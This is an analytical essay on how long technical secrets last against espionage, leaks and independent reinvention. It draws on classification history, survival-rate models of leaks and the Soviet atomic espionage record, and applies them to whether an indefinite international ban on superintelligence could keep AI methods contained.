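# How Long Technical Secrets Survive Espionage, Leaks and Independent Invention

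## What it means for a technical secret to last

A technical secret is knowledge of how to make or do something that its holders try to keep from others, such as the design of a uranium centrifuge or a company's method for growing a large crystal. Governments protect such knowledge through classification, which formally restricts it to people they have cleared to see it. Firms use contracts, locked rooms and lawsuits. A secrecy regime consists of these arrangements, the penalties that back them and the habits that develop around them.

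Military and industrial historians have long asked how well such regimes work. The question has recently become relevant to AI, because some researchers propose an indefinite worldwide ban on building AI beyond a certain level, which would require keeping some technical knowledge out of use for decades.

People who have thought about the record disagree about whether secrets can last. The military journalist Hanson Baldwin said in 1946 that "no military secrets can long be kept". Two years later Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the Second World War, told a meeting of newspaper editors that this contradicted the facts, citing the years in which the United States had hidden its pulse method of detecting submarines. *Security Classification of Information* (Quist 1993), a manual on what governments should classify and for how long, quotes both men. They could both be right,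 because Bush needed the submarine secret to last until the end of one war, while Baldwin was talking about history in general. Measuring how long a secret lasts requires first defining what the secret is, whom it is meant to exclude, and which event counts as losing it.

### Secrets that others can find out for themselves

In February 1946, the physicist Louis Ridenour told a US Senate committee that a secret in the ordinary sense is something others have no way of finding out, such as a number someone has thought of and refuses to tell. The critical mass of uranium-235 (the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction) is different because other physicists can measure it, so someone who knows it and refuses to tell has merely declined to help them.

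Quist's chapter *Subjective and Objective Secrets* builds on this contrast, calling the number a subjective secret and the critical mass an objective one. An invasion date is also subjective. It fits in a sentence, any thief can understand it, the general can change it the night before, and it is worthless the day after. Objective secrets, which include all technical secrets, fill long reports that only specialists can follow. They are facts of nature, so their holder cannot change them after learning of a theft. They may last a long time because discovering them can take a rival great effort, but guarding the reports does not stop a rival from running the experiments.

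### Four layers

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. In October 1945 he told a House committee that the project's secrets fell into about three classes. Some were established scientific facts, which were not secret. Others were solutions to hundreds of practical problems, such as how to purify a metal or handle a dangerous product. Groves thought other nations could solve these too, given money, labour and time, and perhaps by other methods: "We hit one way." The biggest class was the skill of American workers and managers, which he did not expect anyone else to have soon.

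The fact that something can be done is simpler than all these and comes before them. The US Supreme Court observed in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974) that competitors can learn from an invention's public use that a solution exists, even while the method stays hidden, and may then try harder to find it. A research director who knows that a problem has an answer can justify spending that would otherwise look reckless.

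That makes four layers: the fact that the thing can be done, the principle by which it works, the design (the recipe, drawings and dimensions), and the skill of making it. Secrecy can protect a principle or a design, but Quist points out that a state needs other measures, such as export controls, to deny a rival industrial skills and special materials. *Secrecy in Three Acts* (Galison, 2010) describes how Congress, in the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, put scientific ideas, technological principles and device designs into one category, "restricted data". This made it easy to punish almost any disclosure, but the single category doesn't help measure how long a secret lasted, because the layers of "the secret of the bomb" leaked in different years.

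### One coating, three lifetimes

An invented example shows how far apart the dates can be. Suppose a factory makes pumps for ships, and in year 0 its chemists discover a ceramic coating that seawater does not corrode. The factory sells its first coated pump in year 1, so everyone in the trade then knows that such a coating is possible. A rival buys a pump, cuts it up, and by year 3 has found the principle, which is that a trace of a rare metal keeps the ceramic from cracking. In year 6 an engineer changes jobs and takes along the recipe, which covers the bath, the temperatures and the timings. The rival builds a production line at once, but its coatings peel for five years because the recipe leaves out what the operators learned by practice, such as how a bath looks an hour before it goes bad. University chemists work out the principle and publish it in year 9. The rival makes its first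 sound pumps in year 11, and a retired employee prints the full recipe in a memoir in year 25.

| Layer | The rival has it | The public has it |
|---|---|---|
| It can be done | Year 1 | Year 1 |
| Principle | Year 3 | Year 9 |
| Design | Year 6 | Year 25 |
| Skill | Year 11 | Never, in print |

The secret of the coating lasted six years if it ended when a rival knew the recipe, eleven if it ended when a rival had built a coated pump, and twenty-five if it ended when the public knew. The factory's owners probably care most about a fourth figure, the lead time between their own working technology and the rival's. That was ten years, from the first coated pump in year 1 to the rival's in year 11.

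These events can happen in a different order. If an angry chemist had published the recipe in year 2, the rival and the public would have learned it together, and the rival would still have faced years of peeling pumps. A rival may also know a secret and never build anything. A rival who has the recipe usually keeps quiet, so the factory may keep paying to guard a secret that its main competitor already has.

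The case before the Supreme Court in 1974 was a real one of this kind. Harshaw Chemical began research in 1949 on synthetic crystals that detect radiation, and could at first grow them less than two inches across. By 1966, after spending more than a million dollars, it had grown one of 17 inches, which nobody had done before. Former Harshaw employees were behind a competitor, Bicron, founded in August 1969. By April 1970 Bicron had grown a 17-inch crystal too. Harshaw had needed 17 years, and people who had worked there needed about eight months. Yet the trial court found that the secrets at issue had not become public, and it barred the former employees from using 20 of the 40 that Harshaw claimed. By then a rival knew and had built, and the public still did not know. The eight months say little about how a stranger with stolen papers would have fared, though, since Bicron's founders brought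 their experience with them. (Engineers who inherit drawings without that experience often struggle, as several missile programmes found.)

### How secrets end

Outsiders learn military and commercial secrets by the same few routes. Espionage is theft by or for a rival. Leaks are deliberate or careless disclosures by holders, the people authorised to know the secret. Reverse engineering means working out how a thing is made by examining it. Independent invention means reaching the same result without access to the first inventor's work. Authorised release includes declassification, patents and agreed transfers to allies.

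Carelessness may matter as much as spying. Quist's chapter *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?* suggests that one major source of leaks is project workers discussing their work in places that are not secure. It also describes a nuclear weapon whose outer shape was classified. Crews attached it to the underside of an aircraft behind a screen, then removed the screen and let the aircraft taxi away in plain view.

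A secret's lifetime ends when a named outsider has the knowledge. Publication in a newspaper makes that likely, but a secret can survive it. In 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* printed an account of the Battle of Midway from which a careful reader could infer that the United States had broken the Japanese naval code. The Japanese did not notice, and the Americans went on reading their messages.

Staff who leave take with them the knowledge that documents record least well. Courts try to separate the general skill an engineer may take to a new job from the old employer's specific secrets, which the engineer must leave behind. Groves doubted that anyone could separate the two in practice. He told Congress that a scientist who met the same problem two or three years after the war would use the same solution, and that "you cannot strike it out of his brain". Quist's appendix *Classification of Information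 Principles and Trade Secret Law* presents this testimony alongside the court cases, because states and firms face the same difficulty.

Independent invention is the only route to a secret that locks and oaths do not affect. In *Kewanee*, the Supreme Court explained that trade secret law forbids theft and breach of confidence but permits independent invention and reverse engineering, and it compared trade secret law to a sieve and a patent to a barrier. Weber and Lee (2025) report in *Trade Secrets 2025*, a guide for lawyers, that both routes remain lawful in the United States. Similarly, Quist writes that a government classifies information to avoid helping an adversary and does not expect to prevent the adversary from discovering it independently.

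The Court relied on sociologists' studies of multiple discovery to judge how soon someone else would discover a secret independently. The studies found that when one person fails to make a discovery, another usually makes it before long. This evidence was good enough to decide whether inventors who kept secrets would hold back progress. It is weaker for technologies that need a national industry to test, because few people are in a position to make the discovery at all.

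### Classification as a way to buy time

According to Quist, there are two ways to keep information absolutely secret. One is to tell nobody, which makes the information useless to a government. The other is the "Captain Kidd method", named after the legend that the pirate killed the men who had buried his treasure. The remaining option is classification, and Quist claims only that it "buys time".

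How much time classification gains depends on which happens first: the adversary discovers the information independently, someone discloses it by accident, a spy or leaker discloses it on purpose, or the government releases it. Quist measures the gain against the time the information would have taken to reach the adversary without classification. Perfect security would prevent both accidental and deliberate disclosures, but the delay would still end once the adversary made the discovery independently, if the government had not already released the information. Published guesses at the usual delay range from about a year to several decades.

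For most military purposes, delaying the loss of a secret is enough. Plans lose their value once the operation is over, and an army reveals much about a new weapon by deploying it. Quist estimates that technology in some conventional fields has a useful life of about five years. Ridenour argued that a country should protect its scientific lead by "achievement" rather than concealment, letting its scientists talk freely and make faster progress than everyone else.

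Nuclear weapons broke this pattern. British and German radar engineers had countered each other so quickly that a leading set of 1943 was not worth protecting in 1944. But even a crude atomic bomb remains dangerous however old its design, so the knowledge behind it has no natural expiry date. The Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American nuclear work after the war, held that no practical time limit could apply to its secrets. According to Galison, this led to peacetime penalties up to death and to institutions that had to perpetuate themselves because what they guarded would always be dangerous. This is the nearest precedent for secrecy with no end date, though the government it served went on building the weapons itself.

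### What an indefinite AI ban would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft of a ban. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would gather AI chips into monitored data centres. The agreement would have no fixed end date and would last until AI development stopped being catastrophically dangerous, "potentially decades".

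Most of that is control of hardware, but knowledge matters too because methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and which the agreement would allow outside monitored centres, can do 10²² operations in about a week. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that, in the long run, better algorithms are likely to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. For this reason, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats limits on research as a second pillar alongside limits on chips, and the restraint regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) includes a ban on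 research that would weaken its computing thresholds.

The draft agreement would create a more demanding secrecy regime than usual. States may not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist prohibited research, and each must set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries.

A secret that supports a ban has to be kept from every capable actor, because a single developer who builds the prohibited system defeats the ban. Other secrets can still be worth keeping after one adversary has learned them. In 1960, the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany informally agreed to control information about centrifuges, which several countries already had, to slow everyone else down. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. A pact between the United States and China that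 nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

A ban must also deal with independent invention, the one way of losing a secret that classification was never meant to prevent. Ridenour's alternative of staying ahead of competitors doesn't help here, because a ban forbids everyone from advancing the technology. A ban is easier to maintain than a secret in one respect, because it fails only when somebody builds the banned technology. It can therefore survive a good deal of leaked knowledge as long as nobody can get the chips to use it.

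Ordinary classification provides time for something with a foreseeable end, like a war or the deployment of a weapon. A ban meant to provide time for research on making AI safe has no known end date. If that research took sixty years, the restrictions would have to last sixty years. *Against Coercion* (2026) grants that a freeze would be the safest choice if it were permanent and universal, but holds that no one could reliably enforce it in a world without a common government, and notes that every effort to slow development so far has failed. Those failures show how hard it is to get a ban adopted, but they aren't evidence about how long one would last.

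The number of people involved also depends on the layer. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred critical to the most advanced work. They find this somewhat encouraging because governments could keep track of so few people. Around 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and tens of millions may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. No agreement can take back what these people already know, so a ban would mainly have to withhold the skill of the few hundred critical staff and improvements that nobody has yet discovered.

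## Estimating how long a secret will keep

Late in 1969 John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, wanted to know how long the United States could expect to keep classified information from potential enemies. A task force of scientists took up the question, chaired by the physicist Frederick Seitz and including Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. Their answer, which the Defense Science Board (1970) sent to the Secretary of Defense, was openly a guess. Tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, but the Pentagon should not rely on secrecy for more than one year where the information was vital.

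The task force based its five-year estimate on a few remembered cases, mostly nuclear, rather than a data set. Its members pointed out that nobody had ever managed to hide a major breakthrough, and gave the feasibility of the atomic bomb as an example. But feasibility is the hardest part of a technical secret to hide, and they thought production drawings and manufacturing techniques were much more worth protecting. Five years is therefore an average over kinds of knowledge that probably stay secret for very different lengths of time. The members also believed that secrecy slowed American research, and that the Pentagon could usefully cut the volume of classified technical information by as much as 90%. Their estimate may still be right, but people who want less classification have some reason to rate its benefits low.

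The guess is closer to Hanson Baldwin's view than to Vannevar Bush's. Baldwin held that "there is nearly always a definite time limit" on the importance of military secrets. Foster came to doubt that any single number would do, and in 1974 he told a Senate subcommittee that there could be "no magic formula" for how many years to keep a piece of information classified, as *Security Classification of Information* recounts. Presidents tried to set fixed limits themselves. In 1961 Kennedy ordered the most routine class of secrets declassified after 12 years, a 1978 order made six years the general rule, and a 1982 order dropped fixed limits. Swire (2015) argued in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that information technology now exposes secrets that would once have lasted 25 or 50 years.

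### Turning a guess into a rate

These opinions are easier to compare as rates. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that a secret which has survived so far is lost. If h stays the same from year to year, the chance that the secret is still safe after t years is

S(t) = exp(−ht)

This is the continuous version of multiplying together each year's chance of survival. A secret with a 2% annual hazard has about a 98% chance of surviving one year and about a 96% chance (98% of 98%) of surviving two. A secret's half-life, the time by which it has an even chance of being lost, is about 0.69 divided by its annual hazard, h.

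Several routes can end the same secret, and it survives only if it survives all of them. Multiplying the separate chances of survival means adding the hazards:

h = h(leaks) + h(espionage) + h(reinvention)

How long a secret will keep depends mostly on the largest risk to it. A state that halves its risk of losing a secret to espionage, from 0.4% to 0.2% a year, gains very little if rivals have a 5% chance each year of discovering it themselves.

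| Total hazard per year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 690 years | 99% | 90% |
| 1% | 69 years | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 14 years | 61% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 14% | 2 in a billion |

The bottom row matches the task force's guess, because an average life of five years means a hazard of 20% a year. At that rate, 18% of secrets get out within a year, which is too large a risk to take with anything vital. This explains why the task force could mention both five years and one year.

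As the top row shows, a secret has a 90% chance of lasting 100 years only if all the hazards together come to about 0.1% a year. That is about 1/200 of the rate Seitz's group thought typical.

Independent reinvention alone can make a secret unlikely to last a century. If outsiders have a 5% chance of finding it each year, fewer than one secret in a hundred survives that long, even if no holder ever reveals it. At 1% a year, nearly two-thirds are still lost. The rate depends mainly on how many capable people are looking. If ten foreign laboratories are working on the problem, each must have less than one chance in ten thousand of solving it in a given year for their combined chance to stay under 0.1%. Researchers have measured how often software flaws are rediscovered and have surveyed firms about how soon rivals learn of a new process, but for a weapon that only a few states could build,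 there are hardly enough cases to calculate a rate.

There is also little reason to expect the chance of reinvention to stay constant. According to the Defense Science Board, a reasonably sophisticated group can easily recreate some kinds of technical information once it decides the effort is worthwhile. The chance may therefore stay near zero for decades, then jump in the year a rival government funds a programme.

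### Counting the people who know

For leaks and espionage the obvious thing to count is holders. Quist does so in an appendix to his classification manual, *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*. The general formula multiplies the number of people who know the secret by a constant for their disloyalty or carelessness, then by the number of messages each sends, the number of copies, the chance that a reviewer misses the slip, the chance that an outsider gets hold of the message, and the chance that the outsider passes it to an enemy. A spy delivers the secret directly, so for espionage most of these factors equal one and the formula shrinks to

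P = k × N

where N is the number of holders and k is the chance that any one of them deliberately gives the secret to a foreign government.

Quist puts k, the chance that any one holder of a secret is a spy, at about 1 in 100,000. The chance of a spy among a thousand holders is then 1%, and among ten thousand it is 10%. He warns that his constants may be too high or too low by a factor of ten, so the chance for ten thousand holders could be anywhere from 1% to, if the formula is taken literally, 100%. His estimate also excludes leaks to the press. He thinks counting every leak in Washington as a deliberate disclosure would raise k to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

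The survival formula requires a yearly rate, so the constant can't go into it as it stands. Quist derived the constant from the number of cleared Americans publicly known to have given secrets to foreign governments "in recent decades", which makes it the share of people who turned out to be spies over a long, unstated period. If that period was thirty years, the yearly rate would be about 3 in ten million.

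Another figure in the same appendix suggests a higher rate. The Defense Department recorded 93 detected espionage agents for about 1978 to 1988, or roughly nine a year. If two to five million people held clearances at any one time, that is 2 to 5 per million cleared people per year. This is about ten times the rate from the thirty-year reading, which is roughly the margin Quist allowed. The count also depends on the period and on who qualifies as a spy. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers a much longer period, and the Department of Defense summary of it gives 209 people, or about three a year, including some who leaked to the public or broke export laws.

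Unlike the risk from spying, the risk from careless talk grows roughly with the square of the number of people on a project, because any two colleagues who discuss it may be overheard. N people form N(N−1)/2 possible pairs, so a thousand people in one town make 499,500. Splitting them into ten isolated groups of a hundred leaves only 49,500, which is an argument for keeping teams apart even if every member is loyal. This growth can't continue in very large projects, since nobody talks to ten thousand colleagues, and Quist suggests treating a few hundred contacts as a practical ceiling.

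We can't tell from Quist's numbers whether conversations outside secure rooms are a bigger danger than spying. If a hundred people hold a secret and each pair has one such conversation a year, the chance that an enemy learns something is about 5% a year with the most pessimistic values in Quist's summary table, and about 1 in 200 million with the most optimistic. Such a wide range may help a security officer decide where to look first, but Quist himself thought the factors too uncertain for anyone to use them to decide how long information should stay classified.

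### Three scandals and a rate

The best-known attempt to get a yearly rate from real cases came from outside the world of classified research. David Robert Grimes, then at the University of Oxford, wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the Moon landings, by asking how long so many people could have kept quiet. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that each participant has the same small chance p of exposing the secret in a given year, and that one leak is enough. With N participants, the chance that at least one of them talks in a year is

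φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

which is very nearly p times N while that product is small. Grimes then used φ as the hazard rate in the survival formula. (This gives the model an odd ceiling. Since φ can't exceed 1, no crowd of any size reaches a 95% chance of exposure in less than three years. For the smaller groups that matter here the ceiling makes almost no difference.)

Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) programme for collecting internet users' data, in 2013. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the lowest p consistent with that assumption. The last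 column below applies his method to the century target.

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year | Most holders for a 90% chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | about 260 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ | about 250 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | about 4 |

Grimes used only the lowest rate, the one most favorable to the conspirators, and set a stricter target of a 5% risk of exposure. Under those assumptions, a secret can have at most 2,531 participants if it must last five years, 502 for 25 years and 125 for a century.

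At the same lowest rate, a secret with 10,000 holders has a 4% chance of leaking each year and a half-life of about 17 years. Scher and colleagues consider only a few hundred people critical to the most advanced AI work. A group of 300 would have an 88% chance of keeping a secret for a century at the lowest rate, but less than one chance in a thousand at the FBI rate. The model's estimates therefore depend heavily on which scandal is used to set the leak rate.

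Counting jobs also understates the number of holders, because people who leave still know the secret. Suppose 300 posts turn over every ten years and each former employee lives another forty. After fifty years, about 1,500 living people know the secret. With that many holders, even the lowest leak rate gives the secret only a 54% chance of lasting a hundred years. Holders who retire or change employers may also be harder to watch.

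### The correction

Grimes had also modelled secrets that need no new participants, so the number of people who know falls as participants die. In the original graphs, the chance of exposure rose for some years and then declined. Three days after publication, nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, that this was impossible, and compared the falling curves to dead patients coming back to life. A secret that leaked in year 10 is still out in year 40, however many participants have died since.

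The mistake was to put the current number of participants into a formula that assumes the number never changes. Grimes agreed within two hours, and in March 2016 published a *Correction* that adds up the hazard year by year:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫φ dt)

Here L is the chance that the secret is out by year t, and the integral runs from year 0 to year t. In one of the paper's examples, 5,000 people share a secret, each has a yearly leak rate of 5 in a million, and their number halves every ten years. Under the original formula, the chance of exposure peaked at 12% after 14 years and then fell, but under the corrected formula it rises and levels off at about 30%. The error doesn't affect results for a constant number of holders, including all those in the table above.

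If a state stops training new people in a prohibited technique, the yearly risk of exposure falls as those who know it die. But most of the total risk comes in the early decades, when nearly all of them are still alive.

### How far the three cases can be trusted

The reader comments covered the estimates as well as the calculus. The science writer Martin Robbins objected that the FBI rate was more than fifty times the other two and that nobody could derive a general value from so few cases. The journal's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none. Both remarks are fair, since three cases are enough to show what a calculation would look like but far too few to choose between 4 holders and 260.

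The head counts are also rough. For PRISM, Grimes used the entire staff of the NSA. As Robbins (2017) remarked in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, that includes everyone from the director to the janitor. Grimes did this deliberately, because a larger N gives a lower p and so favours the secret-keepers. But if only 300 people knew about PRISM, the rate per holder was a hundred times higher, and the century target allows two or three holders instead of 260. Anyone who uses the lowest rate should therefore count people as Grimes did, with the 260 covering an organisation's whole staff. The number who understand the secret would have to be much smaller.

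*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) found an error in the opposite direction. Grimes dated the Tuskegee secret from 1947, when penicillin was available and withholding it became, in his view, unethical. Hagen answers that deceiving the men was wrong from the start in 1932, and that the question in any case is how long people kept quiet. Counting 40 years instead of 25 lowers the Tuskegee rate to about 2.6 in a million, below Grimes's best-case figure, and raises the limit on how many people could keep a secret for a century from about 250 to about 400.

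Hagen's more damaging objection is to Grimes's assumption that a single leak is enough to end a secret. The AT&T technician Mark Klein said publicly in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, but little changed until Snowden produced documents seven years later. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals throughout the study. These secrets ended when the public believed them, which can happen long after the first disclosure.

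A technical secret is lost once one competent engineer on the other side has it, and that engineer can test a stolen recipe instead of having to trust the thief. A scandal has to reach the public. This suggests that technical secrets should be lost sooner after a leak than scandals are. On the other hand, a whistleblower can reveal a scandal in a sentence, while a useful account of how to build something may fill thousands of pages. Buxtun and Whitehurst acted because they thought something wrong was going on, and a metallurgist who believes in the work has no such reason to talk. But foreign governments and competitors will pay the metallurgist, and nobody was offering money for the Tuskegee files. It is hard to say whether the rate for technology should be higher or lower than Grimes's, and his three cases don't settle it because none of them concerns how to make anything.

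The model also treats all holders as alike and independent of one another. Ross (2022) doubts both assumptions in *Can You Keep a Secret?*. Someone who has kept quiet for twenty years is more likely than a newcomer to stay quiet for the next year, whereas Grimes (2021) calls the process memoryless in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. People in a hierarchy also affect each other, because superiors can threaten subordinates into silence.

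Group size may also affect behaviour. Quist mentions that the Justice Department would probably not investigate a leak when several hundred people had access to the document, because there were too many suspects. If the people who hold a secret know this, each has less to fear in a large group, and the risk of a leak grows faster than the number of holders.

Differences between secrets matter even more than differences between people. Suppose half of all secrets have a hazard of 10% a year and the other half 0.1%. About 45% would survive a century, nearly all from the low-hazard half, but putting the average hazard of about 5% into the formula would predict only 0.6%. After thirty years, about 95% of the surviving secrets would be from the low-hazard half, so a secret that has lasted that long is much more likely to keep than a new one. An average lifetime, such as the task force's five years,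 can therefore be accurate but almost useless for predicting how long the best-kept secrets will last, and those are the ones that matter for a regime meant to last a century.

### Secrets that never enter the sample

Every list of lost secrets leaves out secrets that are still being kept. The Skepchick blog post *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to judging toupees, where people notice only the bad ones and conclude that all toupees look bad.

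Studying only the secrets that came out can greatly overstate the hazard. Suppose a government creates 100 secrets, and ten come out over the next ten years, after five years on average. A historian who can study only those ten will correctly report that they lasted five years on average, but will infer a hazard of 20% a year. The other 90 have each lasted ten years so far. Together, the 100 secrets have been at risk for 950 secret-years (10 × 5 + 90 × 10), with ten losses, so the true hazard is close to 1% a year, and the historian's estimate is nearly twenty times too high.

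Grimes acknowledged that exposed cases might bias the rate upwards, but thought his other assumptions were generous enough to make up for it. Ross replies that nobody can check this. Secrets that are still safe may have stricter guards or fewer holders than the exposed ones, but researchers can measure these differences only after the secrets have come out.

Officials with access to the files have more espionage cases to work from. In 2002 Herbig and Martin Wiskoff published a study of 150 cases of espionage against the United States, and History News Network quotes their warning that government records held other cases that were still classified. But officials also err, because they count a secret as safe until they discover the theft. John Walker, a cryptographer in the US Navy, betrayed its secrets for 20 years before his arrest in 1985, according to Herbig. An official survey of naval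 secrets in 1984 would have listed everything he had sold as still secure.

Outsiders tend to overestimate the risk that a secret will be lost, while the people keeping it tend to underestimate that risk. A historian can reduce the outsiders' error by choosing a set of technologies before finding out how well their secrets lasted, and then counting the years in which nothing leaked as well as the losses. The keepers' error is harder to correct because it takes evidence from rivals, whose archives often stay closed for decades.

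## Espionage and the atomic bomb

Much of the Soviet side of the atomic bomb's history is now public. In the mid-1990s Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, took handwritten notes from Soviet intelligence files on the Manhattan Project, and in 1995 the United States began releasing Soviet wartime cables that its codebreakers had deciphered. TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025) reports that Russia's foreign intelligence service handed over more papers in October 2025, including a 14-page memorandum by Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project. Historians can now often say both when the Americans or British made an advance and when Moscow heard about it.

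Few wartime projects had tighter security than the Manhattan Project. Groves put the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, in the New Mexico desert, and let most workers know only their own part of the job. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the peak workforce at about 125,000, and about 500,000 people worked on the project at some point. Germany and Japan seem to have learned little about it. The Soviet Union, an ally, collected about 10,000 typed pages of information on it, by one Soviet estimate.

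### What reached Moscow, and when

In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD reported that a uranium bomb was feasible. A summary reached Moscow in September. Most American scientists learned of the report no earlier than Moscow did, because the official who ran their programme had filed his copy without showing it to them. Ord identifies the spy who passed it on as John Cairncross, private secretary to Lord Hankey, a minister who helped supervise the British project. The historian John Earl Haynes explains in an interview for the Nuclear Museum that this post would have let Cairncross read every report that came to Hankey's office.

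Cairncross denied supplying the first atomic material, and the Soviet files conflict on who did. In a footnote to documents published in Russia, the KGB named another British spy, the diplomat Donald Maclean, under the cover name Leaf, as a letter in The New York Review of Books pointed out. But the journalist Ian Burrell quotes a memorandum in which Pavel Fitin, the wartime head of Soviet foreign intelligence, credits Cairncross. The confusion may come from translation, because Cairncross's cover name was that of the composer Liszt, which Russian spells the same way as "leaf". Fitin also dated the delivery to the end of 1941, which would make the delay closer to five months than two.

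The reports of 1941 had little effect at first. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police, thought they were probably a ploy to lure the country into an expensive dead end, according to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*.

More news came through careless talk. In March 1942 Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia University, was walking to the New York subway with an old friend who was working for Soviet intelligence. Hiskey asked him to imagine a bomb that could destroy the whole city. When the friend scoffed, Hiskey lost his temper and said more than he meant to, then swore him to silence. The friend reported the conversation on 28 March. Moscow replied on 5 April that the story was accurate but exaggerated, and sent back seven questions. Vassiliev copied out both messages in *Yellow Notebook No.1*.

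By August 1943 Moscow's main source on both the British and the American work was Engelbert Broda, an Austrian émigré at a laboratory in Cambridge, England. The laboratory, over which Groves had no authority, received American progress bulletins under an exchange agreement between the two allies.

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, joined the British project in 1941. Britain vouched for him when it sent him to the United States, and the Americans accepted this without further inquiry, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Fuchs spent most of 1944 in New York working on uranium separation, then moved to Los Alamos in August and stayed until 1946. By October 1945 he had given Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He later ran theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory, until his arrest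 in early 1950.

Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist at Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb to the Soviets in October 1944, nine months before the first test. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant and machinist at the same laboratory, supplied sketches and notes on parts he had helped to make, in September 1945 according to Ord. George Koval, an American whom Soviet intelligence had recruited by 1939 while he was living in the Soviet Union, became a radiation officer at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1944. He probably passed on what he learned there in 1945, but nobody has established the dates precisely enough to measure a delay.

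| Advance | In the West | In Moscow | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that a bomb was practicable | July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months |
| Evidence that plutonium would serve in a bomb | Early 1941 | March 1943 | About 2 years |
| First working reactor | December 1942 | March 1943 (that natural uranium would do) | 3 months |
| Outline of the plutonium bomb | Tested July 1945 | October 1944 to March 1945 | None: 4 to 9 months before the test |
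| Detailed description of the plutonium bomb | Tested July 1945 | October 1945 | 3 months after the test |

Ord puts the delays at roughly two months to two years. His own dates would extend the upper end to nearly three years, because American physicists had worked out in theory by May 1940 that plutonium should work in a bomb. The list also covers only advances known to have reached Moscow, so the delay for a typical secret of the project was probably longer.

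The number of spies is a rough check on Quist's estimate that about one holder in 100,000 will betray a secret to a foreign government. At that rate, a workforce of half a million would contain five spies, close to the number historians have found. But the average for a whole workforce is a poor guide to the rate in the laboratory with the most valuable secrets, since most of those workers were labourers and plant operators who knew little worth passing on. Between 2,000 and 5,000 scientists may have worked at Los Alamos, and at least four spies did. That is roughly one in a thousand, or a hundred times Quist's rate, though the comparison is loose because Greenglass was not a scientist.

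In August 1950, codebreakers at the Armed Forces Security Agency wrote that the FBI had identified and arrested "all major figures" in the ring (AFSA, 1950), but Hall and Koval were still free. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) recounts that until 1995 the public knew of only two spies at Los Alamos, Fuchs and Greenglass. The article identified a fourth, Oscar Seborer, more than seventy years after he had worked there. Even when the FBI and Army intelligence identified a spy during the war, as they did with Hiskey, prosecutors did not always bring a case, and they never charged him with spying (Klehr and Haynes, *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*).

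### What the silence gave away

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist then serving as an army lieutenant, saw some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from them. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume, according to Scientific Russia's short biography *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. American physicists had been withholding papers since 1940, and it was 1946 before the Army moved to release the research that *Physical Review*, their main journal, had been unable to print (APS News, 2024).

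It is hard to tell how much Flerov's letter mattered, since Moscow already had the British summary and Hiskey's outburst. But Beria could dismiss a stolen report as disinformation, and several years of journals without fission papers would have been much harder to fake.

Papers that did appear seem to have done less damage. In 1940 an American team published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and colleagues protested that publishing it was reckless. Soviet physicists made use of the article only three years later, after spies had told them why plutonium mattered. Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have hidden the gap in the journals.

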